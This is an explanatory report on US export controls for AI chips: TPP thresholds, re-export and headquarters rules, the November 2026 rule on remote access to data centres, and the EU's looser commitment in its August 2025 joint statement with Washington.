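# Export controls on AI chips in trade agreements: re-export restrictions, security standards and the EU's role

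## AI chips, export licences and the tariff bargains of 2025

Governments use export controls on AI chips to decide who abroad may receive the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022. In its 2025 trade negotiations, it also asked governments that wanted lower tariffs to help keep the chips away from China. Malaysia, Taiwan and others signed treaty clauses to this effect, while the European Union accepted a looser promise in a joint statement with Washington on 21 August 2025. All these promises rely on US law, which defines some terms in its own way. For example, a "transfer" can take place even if the machine stays where it is.

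### What the chips do and why governments want them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor with many small units that multiply and add numbers in parallel. An ordinary processor does only a few of these calculations at a time. Modern AI models need a great many of them, because each model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. To produce a single word, a computer repeatedly multiplies the input by these parameters and adds up the results. The H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

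Large AI models need more than one chip. Just running a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 140 gigabytes of memory. For models up to that size, Nvidia offers a version of the H100 with 94 gigabytes, which it bridges in pairs to reach 188. Training a model takes vastly more arithmetic than running it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A single H100 at its peak rate would need about 320 years for that. Ten thousand of them would need twelve days, or rather longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their peak. To slow a rival's AI, a government therefore has to keep the rival from assembling chips by the thousand, but it need not stop every chip.

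Washington's reasons for wanting this have been military from the start. In its rule of October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited China's defence modernisation and its strategy of fusing civilian and military development. The accountancy firm KPMG (2022) listed the uses behind the rule as better military decision-making, weapons design and surveillance, including surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities. The economic argument has since grown. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, and expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". These are the reasons of the government that imposes the controls, and one may doubt how much of the military gain depends on the newest chips. But the same H100 can serve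 a chatbot or a weapons laboratory, and nothing about the hardware shows which, so controls have to be based on where a chip is and who uses it.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan. Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces it. *H100*, a page for users of the University of Tübingen's computing cluster, gives the process as TSMC 4N. The US can control chips made in Taiwan because its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain US technology or equipment. It also has a practical means of enforcement, because BIS can cut off a foreign company that breaks the rules from further American supplies, which no advanced chip factory can easily do without.

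### One server, three legal events

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian items with possible military use. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS does not always draft the rules itself. It announced its latest chip rule, in November 2026, as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

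Suppose a dealer in California sells a server with eight H100 chips to a distributor in Malaysia and ships it there. This is an export, which BIS defines as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The distributor then sells the server to a data-centre company in the same city. This is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16* defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A year later the data-centre company ships the server to Shenzhen. This is a re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If the law forbids this shipment, it is also diversion, meaning that a lawfully exported item has gone to a user, use or country that its licence or the law rules out.

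A shipment that stops in other countries on the way still counts as an export to its intended final destination. If the Californian dealer had meant the server for Shenzhen from the start and only routed it through Malaysia, the whole journey would count as an export to China.

Chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a foreign customer never pass through the United States, and BIS treats these "exports from abroad" together with re-exports. Since BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026, BIS may consider a licence application to export an H200, a successor to the H100, from the United States to China, but it will still almost certainly refuse an application to send the same chip there from a third country.

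A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and most trade doesn't need one. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers*, whether a licence is needed depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, and who will use it for what. Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, which lets the seller proceed without applying if it meets the conditions. When an application is necessary, the outcome depends heavily on which review policy BIS applies. Officials consider the particular sale under case-by-case review, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, and few companies apply.

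The list of destinations that require a licence for chips of the H100's class changed on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a licence is required for countries in three BIS groups, which cover national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted buyers there that have their headquarters in the United States. The server in the example therefore now needs one licence for its first leg and another for the sale across town.

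Shipping the same server to Frankfurt would ordinarily have required no licence, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company or planned to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. No EU member state appears in any of the three groups. Sending the server on from Frankfurt to Shenzhen would still require a licence. The US is therefore less concerned about chips entering the EU than about their possible re-export.

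The chip rules refer repeatedly to Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo group. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and others in the group. BIS takes the names from the State Department, whose list prevails if the two differ. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately each time. A company can look up whether a country is in D:5, whereas the US-EU joint statement does not define its phrase "destinations of concern".

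### Measuring a chip

To say which chips it means, BIS uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

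Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the most powerful version of the H100. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is 989.5 trillion operations a second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. The calculation is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

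The 8-bit figures give the same result, since the chip handles numbers of half the length at twice the speed: 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. At 64 bits, the H100 performs only 67 trillion operations a second, and the product would be 4,288, below the threshold of 4,800 for the strictest category of chip. But the highest value counts, so the H100 is at more than three times the threshold. Smaller chips can also fall into this category, from a TPP of 1,600, if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. BIS introduced this scheme in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced a more complicated set of criteria.

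The January 2026 policy sets a second, higher threshold. BIS will consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 needs a licence, but it falls below both limits, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second, so BIS may approve its export to China. The bandwidth limit compensates for a weakness of TPP, which measures peak arithmetic performance but ignores how fast a chip can fetch data.

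### How tariffs and export controls came to the same table

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump ordered a review of trade policy that included export controls. The White House's *America First Trade Policy* (2025) told the Secretaries of State and Commerce to look for loopholes and to recommend "enforcement mechanisms to incentivize compliance by foreign countries", expressly including trade measures. On 2 April, the White House's *Executive Order 14257* (2025) declared the US trade deficit a national emergency and put an extra duty on imports from all trading partners, starting at 10 per cent and soon to rise for many. A week later, the White House's *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates to Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* restated that the order allowed the president to lower the duty for a partner that remedied its trade practices and would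 "align sufficiently with the United States on economic and national security matters".

On 31 July, the White House (2025) set revised rates of 19 per cent for Malaysia and 20 per cent for Taiwan. For most EU goods it set a total rate of 15 per cent, including the ordinary duty, so a product with a normal duty of 2.5 per cent was charged another 12.5 percentage points. According to the order, some partners had agreed or were about to agree to "meaningful trade and security commitments", while others had negotiated but failed to align sufficiently with the United States. By September, the White House's *Modifying the Scope of Reciprocal Tariffs* used "trade and security agreements" as the official name for the bargains.

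The tariff orders were vague about what alignment on security would involve. The AI Action Plan, also of July 2025, was more specific. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it called for allies to follow US export controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American companies no longer may. Washington would threaten allies that did so anyway with the foreign direct product rule or "secondary tariffs". None of this shows that any government got a lower tariff by agreeing to a clause on chips, and the July tariff order does not mention chips. But trade ministers who came to Washington to discuss car duties could now expect US officials to raise chip exports too.

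It is less obvious what Washington stood to gain from a trade deal, since it claimed to have the necessary powers already. On BIS's reading, the EAR apply to a US-origin item however often it is resold or re-exported, so the company in Malaysia that sent the server to Shenzhen was breaking US rules whether or not Malaysia had signed an agreement. But those rules apply to the companies and people who handle the chips. BIS can fine a distributor afterwards or cut off its supplies, but it cannot open a crate at Port Klang or Rotterdam without permission from the local authorities, who have their own customs officers, company registers and courts. A trade agreement can bind a government to use these resources, or it can merely have that government repeat what US law already demands of its companies.

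## How US law follows a chip after it has left the seller

A foreign company has duties under US export law only if the item it handles is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists several ways an item can fall under the regulations, some of which apply to goods that have never been in the United States. BIS may require a licence, now or later, from whoever holds an item subject to the EAR, though not every sale of such an item needs one.

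### Origin, content and tools

The simplest ground for US jurisdiction is a chip's US origin, which stays the same however many times the chip is resold. Foreign goods are also under US law while they pass through the United States, even if they only change planes there between two foreign countries.

A foreign product with American parts is subject to the EAR if those parts make up more than a certain share of its value. The permitted share, called *de minimis*, is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few countries under heavy sanctions. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, the exporter counts only the American parts that would need a licence or a licence exception if shipped to the same destination on their own.

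Suppose a German company builds a €200,000 measuring instrument with €60,000 of American parts, of which €40,000 would need a licence for China. The American share that counts for China is 40,000 ÷ 200,000, or 20 per cent, and as far as this rule goes the company may sell the instrument there without asking BIS. For North Korea even ordinary American parts count, so the share is 30 per cent and the instrument is subject to the EAR. The company does this calculation itself and must keep a record of its method. For some sensitive goods BIS allows no American share.

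Neither ground fits an H100 very well, because the American contribution to a chip made in Taiwan is mostly design and know-how. BIS relies instead on the foreign direct product rule, a family of rules in § 734.9 of the EAR. The rule for AI chips, in paragraph (h), sets one condition on the product and another on its destination.

To meet the product condition, an item must be on BIS's list of advanced chips and computers that contain them, and it must be linked to US technology in one of two ways. The item may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as a chip-design program. Or it may come from a foreign factory that is, or has a major component that is, the direct product of listed US technology or software. One essential machine on the production line can therefore be enough to create the second link, even if a Dutch or Japanese company built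 it.

The destination condition now does little to limit which sales the rule covers. The first version, of October 2022, extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items bound for China or for particular entities there, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The current text covers items that the seller knows are going to "any location worldwide", a condition that every sale meets. It also covers chips that someone will build into a computer, so chips remain subject to US law even if a German firm mounts them in its own server. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the worldwide scope in its November 2026 rule.

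The rule can even reach chips that a Chinese company designed. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used certain of Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. BIS reasoned that the chips were probably made with American software or equipment without the necessary licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges as possible penalties. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur could therefore face US penalties for using a Chinese chip bought from a Chinese seller.

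### Licence conditions and the Entity List

BIS can also attach conditions to a licence that apply after delivery. Under its January 2026 policy on sales to China, BIS expects the buyer to screen its own customers and to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The applicant must name any remote users who are located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Most sales to the EU need no licence, so BIS does not set such conditions for them.

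The Entity List restricts trade based on who the buyer is. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to list foreign persons the government has determined to be a threat to US national security or foreign policy, and to restrict exports, re-exports and in-country transfers to them. For some listed companies, a footnote to the entry applies a further foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item that meets the rule's product condition is then subject to the EAR if the seller knows that the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the consignee or the end user.

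However, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS tried to stop this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended the new rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the delay with the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. If that is right, the US has traded away some of the reach of its export controls, at least for now.

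### The address and the parent company

For AI chips, BIS has another way of dealing with subsidiaries. In early 2023, a Chinese technology company could have set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and ordered a thousand H100s for a data centre in Johor. BIS required no licence for Malaysia as a destination. If the subsidiary was not on any list and the chips stayed in Johor, with no re-export to China, the Chinese company could have used a thousand chips that it could not lawfully have imported, without anyone breaking the rules.

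This is the weakness of control by destination, under which the need for a licence depends on where the chips are going. BIS therefore added a headquarters test in its October 2023 rule. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the buyer is. The subsidiary in Johor counts as Chinese for this purpose, as would one in Dublin.

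The test is harder for sellers to apply than checking a delivery address. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* notes that knowing where the immediate customer is based is not enough, because the seller has to find the company at the top of the ownership chain. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners, but some company registers do not show them. The test also does not catch a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners that secretly buys chips for a Chinese firm, or that keeps the chips and rents them out. BIS began to restrict large-scale renting only in November 2026.

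### A year of doubt

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful class of chip from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

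After this announcement, § 742.6 still contained the worldwide requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, and the headquarters requirement was part of it. It was unclear whether BIS had suspended both. BIS had disavowed the "new" compliance requirements, and the headquarters requirement was older than the rule. But BIS had made its announcement in a press release and had not changed the text of the regulations. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that this left companies to make their own decisions about risk. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release counted as a rule.

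A year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". It also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

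BIS probably had the better argument on the wording, but it is harder to say how much damage the doubt had done. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which a single anonymous source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed the company of the requirement by letter, so the guidance changed nothing for Nvidia. If Nvidia complied with the letter, then either other companies, such as server makers and distributors, sold most of those chips, or the estimate is too high.

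Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, objected that the guidance left another gap open, because chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to look hard at whether a customer ordering advanced chips was a shell company for a Chinese firm. BIS returned to both matters in its rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, kept the headquarters requirement, and made it harder for chip designers in countries that need a licence to show that their products are not AI chips.

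### From Taiwan to Shenzhen by way of Frankfurt

These rules overlap, as the following example shows. Suppose that in December 2026 a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server with eight H100 chips and sells it to a cloud company in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt company resells it to a trader in Singapore, who sends it to Shenzhen.

The server is subject to the EAR from the start because its chips are made with American tools and software. But the manufacturer needs no US licence to send it to Frankfurt unless the cloud company fails the headquarters test or has large Chinese customers. The manufacturer is responsible for checking both. BIS can penalise it for selling to a disguised Chinese subsidiary if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, who the buyer was. The authorities in Taiwan can inspect the crate before it leaves and apply their own export law, which the manufacturer must also obey.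 Under the express terms of the EAR, complying with them does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law.

The sale to Singapore is a re-export, so the Frankfurt company is now responsible for obtaining any US licence. Until 18 November 2026 it would have needed one only in certain cases, such as when the trader had a Chinese parent or the company knew that the server was going on to China. BIS now requires licences for Singapore too, so the company needs one unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group. If it ships without a required licence, it is liable under US law even if the trader is honest. German customs officers can hold the crate only if they have a ground in German or EU law, and a missing US licence is not in itself an offence in Germany.

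The last leg, from Singapore to Shenzhen, is also a re-export, and BIS would almost certainly refuse the trader a licence for it. If the trader sends the server anyway, the trader is liable, and so is the Frankfurt company if it knew of the plan. Only Singapore can stop the server at the port or search the trader's office. Once the server is in Shenzhen, only the Chinese authorities could seize it, and they have no reason to.

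BIS can still put the trader and the Chinese buyer on the Entity List. Listing is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, and it would put a server manufacturer out of business. But a trader with only a rented office and a bank account may simply register another company. US law is therefore weakest at the point in the supply chain where diversion is most likely, and that is where help from the Singapore authorities matters most.

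### Is Cyprus an embargoed country?

The headquarters test depends on Country Group D:5, which has at times included Cyprus, an EU member, because of an arms embargo the United States imposed in 1987, before Cyprus joined the EU. The State Department suspended the embargo for a limited period from 1 October 2022 and has had to renew the suspension since. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus welcomes US renewal of arms embargo exemption* (2026), Washington has renewed it for the US fiscal year from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027.

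BIS keeps its own table of country groups, which can lag behind the State Department's list. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* recounts that the State Department took Cambodia off its list in November 2025, which in effect removed the country from D:5, but BIS did not amend its table until February 2026. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that the discrepancy confused exporters, even though the State Department's list prevails.

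On the same principle, Cyprus should count as outside D:5 for as long as the suspension lasts. A company headquartered in Limassol can then buy AI chips on the same terms as one in Munich. Because this is a suspension rather than a removal, a cautious seller might want BIS to confirm the point before shipping a large order. If Washington let the suspension lapse, every company with an ultimate parent in Cyprus would need a licence under the wording of the May 2026 guidance, including subsidiaries in other EU countries. The suspension doesn't help a Limassol company whose own parent is in Moscow or Shenzhen, because BIS treats that company as Russian or Chinese.

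### Authority without police

In the server's journey, the United States claims authority over a German reseller and a Singaporean one, even if neither has an American owner, employee or office. International law has long distinguished between making rules about conduct abroad and enforcing them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states considerable freedom to make such rules, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. An American official who wants to count the servers in a Singapore warehouse therefore needs the consent of the Singapore government.

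A foreign government can refuse to allow a BIS check on a company, but the company may then face US trade restrictions. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with the company more burdensome. If the check was still blocked after another 60 days, BIS would move to add the company to the Entity List.

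Some governments have objected to the rules themselves as well as to their enforcement. The classic dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including companies that merely used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this violated international law, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality that could give the United States jurisdiction over the people who hold them. That year, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the embargo. The United States lifted the measures in November without conceding the legal point.

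The objection applies at least as strongly to AI chips. If a sale from Frankfurt to Singapore is lawful in both places, a US licence requirement replaces two other governments' judgement of the risk with Washington's, and those governments' voters cannot remove the US officials who decide.

The United States defends these controls partly on security grounds and partly by pointing to the chips' connection with American technology. In its 2024 rule, BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act, which directs it to control items that could serve military programmes threatening the United States "or its allies". It also argued that foreign manufacturers rely on US software, technology or tools to produce many of the chips, and that its foreign direct product rules cover only "specific combinations of items, destinations, end users, or end uses". One can also argue that nobody has to buy American technology,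 and that a seller may reasonably attach conditions to what it sells.

The last of these points is partly fair, but a company can hardly decline American technology when no advanced chip factory works without it. The claim that the rules are narrow has also become less convincing, because the rule for AI chips now applies to every destination. A server on its way from Taiwan to Frankfurt is under US jurisdiction even when BIS sees no danger in the sale. BIS could answer that jurisdiction places little burden on the buyer as long as no licence is necessary, but that can change quickly, as it did for the five countries BIS added in November 2026.

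In the same rule, BIS said it would also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system. BIS cannot command foreign police or customs officers, but Washington can use tariffs and access to chips to put pressure on their governments.

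## When a restricted company rents the chip instead of buying it

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can still rent one from a cloud company in Johor or Frankfurt. It uploads its data and programs, pays by the hour for the chips to run them, and downloads the result. If it has trained an AI model, the result is a file of parameters. A model with 700 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The chips stay where the seller delivered them and still belong to the company that bought them, so no re-export takes place and customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

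A restricted company can also carry its data to the rented chips on hard drives instead of sending it over a network. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives, to train models on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre. The drives held training data, which the chip controls do not cover, and the chips stayed in the data centre.

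### What the law allowed, and how much companies used it

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly concluded that a company that let foreigners run a program on its American server did not export the program, provided they could not download it or obtain its code. Both opinions predate the controls on AI chips.

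BIS had narrowed this freedom slightly by November 2026. In May 2025 it warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In its January 2026 policy, BIS made checks on remote users a condition of selling chips to China. But a Malaysian operator was still free to rent its chips to an ordinary commercial customer from Shanghai. Renting was the obvious lawful alternative for a company that could not buy chips because of the headquarters test.

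Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rented. BIS gave no figure when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Most of the evidence is individual cases reported in the press. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in South-East Asia. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta through an Indonesian telecoms company. These reports suggest that leading Chinese developers relied on foreign data centres for some of their most important work, but they don't show what share of their computing was done there. The Reuters estimate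 of hundreds of thousands of chips, from the dispute over the headquarters test, covers chips that Chinese companies' subsidiaries bought, not chips they rented.

### How the rule of November 2026 works

BIS issued its new control as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027. The text mostly uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI", because an executive order changed the term. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations on the rule's origin outside the agency: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

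The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if the party doing so knows that they are for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies caught by the headquarters test. The control still applies to the chip, and the section does not declare renting to be an export, so BIS could restrict remote access without withdrawing the 2009 opinion.

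BIS describes the control as applying to data centres "wherever located", but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) summarises it as covering data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". That is a serious mistake for European readers, who might conclude that a data centre in Frankfurt is exempt. Sales of these chips to data centres in China needed a licence long before November. BIS has now added control over data centres in countries it otherwise trusts.

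In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, which BIS may infer from a person's deliberate disregard of the facts. A server manufacturer therefore cannot protect itself by not asking whom the data centre serves. Indirect access also counts, so a cloud company that rents in bulk to a reseller has to consider the reseller's customers.

The control covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own. According to Morrison Foerster, sellers also can no longer rely on the *de minimis* rule. A foreign manufacturer that knows its product will go to a data centre with a prohibited use must now take account of the American chip inside, however small the chip's share of the product's value.

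A data centre can also become subject to the control years after it receives its chips. If a Frankfurt operator that has served only German customers starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, although the chips do not move. The owner or operator must get a licence before providing the computing power, even if it had no part in the original export.

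This reasoning is harder to apply to services that were already running. If a data centre had a large Chinese customer before the rule and continues to serve it, neither the use nor the user changes. BIS nevertheless requires the operator to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual, because BIS usually penalises a breach with a fine. Morrison Foerster describe BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as significant but contestable. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 would give an operator a respectable defence of its past conduct, but they would help less if BIS refused to license its next order of chips.

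BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the access exclusively for this purpose and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements. Exclusive use will be difficult to verify, because the same chips could also train a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' confidentiality may not be able to tell. Some shipments that were already on their way also receive 30 days of relief.

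The exemption for companies with American headquarters is part of the licence requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company that serves a large Chinese customer from Frankfurt may therefore still be subject to the data-centre control.

### Twelve million in chips

The computing power becomes "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

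12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A customer with 758 H100s is therefore just over the threshold. Operators usually install these chips in servers of eight, so in practice it takes 95 servers, or 760 chips. The number is the same for the H200, which calculates at the same speed. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity. That gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 chips are enough. At that rate, the 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Nvidia presented the Rubin generation in January 2026. Its published speed for training with 4-bit numbers implies a TPP of about 140,000, which puts the limit at about 86 chips, slightly more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation will bring smaller installations under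 the control.

BIS says it is targeting a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, offers a test of that level. DeepSeek reported that training the model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s, the largest number that stays below the threshold. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing than that. Still, a company could train a capable model without any licence by renting fewer chips for longer, because TPP measures the speed of the chips and the rule sets no limit on how long a customer may use them.

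A customer could also spread its work over several places. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by putting half of a customer's chips in Frankfurt and half in Paris if it runs the sites as one. But a company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected cloud companies might stay below the threshold with each one. Training a single model across all three would be slow because the chips must exchange results constantly, but the company could train three smaller models or use the chips to serve its users.

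### A Chinese-owned customer in Frankfurt

A German-owned cloud company in Frankfurt might rent 400 H100s to a software company in Munich, which belongs to a Luxembourg holding company owned by a group in Shenzhen. All the programmers work in Germany, but the customer's computing power counts towards the threshold because its ultimate parent is in China. At 15,832 per chip, the total is about 6.3 million, which is below the threshold, so the cloud company needs no US licence to serve this customer.

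If the customer doubles its order to 800 chips, the total rises to 12.7 million, and the cloud company must ask BIS for a licence before it makes the additional chips available. Switching from 400 H100s to 400 B200s also requires a licence because it raises the total to 14.4 million (400 × 36,000), but a sales department that only counts chips would miss this change.

BIS has not made clear whether the threshold applies to each customer with a Chinese headquarters or parent, or to all of them combined. It describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If the combined total counts, ten such customers with 80 H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator would add them together. Morrison Foerster also suggest that operators consider separating the computing power for these customers from the rest.

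BIS reviews applications case by case, so the Munich company may get its chips. But it would have to wait for Washington to decide on a contract between two German companies for the use of machines in Germany, while its competitor with a French parent would not. The category includes well-known manufacturers such as Volvo Cars, which is based in Gothenburg but majority-owned by Geely of Hangzhou. Carmakers need a great deal of computing power to develop driver assistance.

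If the cloud company ignores the rule, it will probably face the consequences through its suppliers. A server manufacturer that knows about the Munich customer needs a licence for its next delivery to Frankfurt. The manufacturer will want the cloud company to certify who its customers are, and may refuse to deliver if it gets no answer.

### Whether "leakage" includes renting

In the joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to adopt security requirements to avoid "technology leakage to destinations of concern". Neither side has defined leakage, and it is doubtful whether the word covers rented computing. A company that rents a chip gets the results of calculations on its own data, but it does not learn how the chip works and cannot take it apart or pass it on. At the time of the statement, BIS still held that cloud computing was outside the EAR, so the EU could hardly have known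 that it was promising to restrict cloud computing.

The purpose of the statement can also support the opposite reading. If the aim is to deny China the benefit of advanced chips, it matters little whether a laboratory in Shenzhen trains its model on a smuggled server or on a rented one in Frankfurt. The EU also said that its requirements would be in line with those of the United States, which now cover remote access. But on this reading the EU's promise would grow whenever Washington tightened its rules, and a sentence about plans is weak support for such a broad promise.

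The case for including remote access is strongest when the user is in China and the trained model ends up there. But the Munich company's chips and users are both in Germany, and its only link to China is its ownership, so this is hard to describe as leakage to a "destination". If the US wants European governments to help with such customers, it would do better to ask them for an explicit commitment on remote access.

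### Benefits and costs of the control

The main argument for the control is consistency. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to own a thousand H100s in Johor, so it made little sense to let it rent them without one. A weapons laboratory can run the same calculations on a rented chip as on one it owns. BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

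Renting does, however, leave the supplier with more control than selling. A cloud company can cut off a customer in an afternoon, but a seller cannot recall a server already in Shenzhen. A Chinese company that can no longer rent openly may turn to smuggled chips, which neither the supplier nor BIS can monitor. But being able to cut off a customer helps only if the operator notices misuse in time, and operators generally do not inspect what their customers train. Ending the contract also does not recover a finished model that the customer has already downloaded. The rule also removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model parameters, so BIS now depends even more on controlling the chips before training begins.

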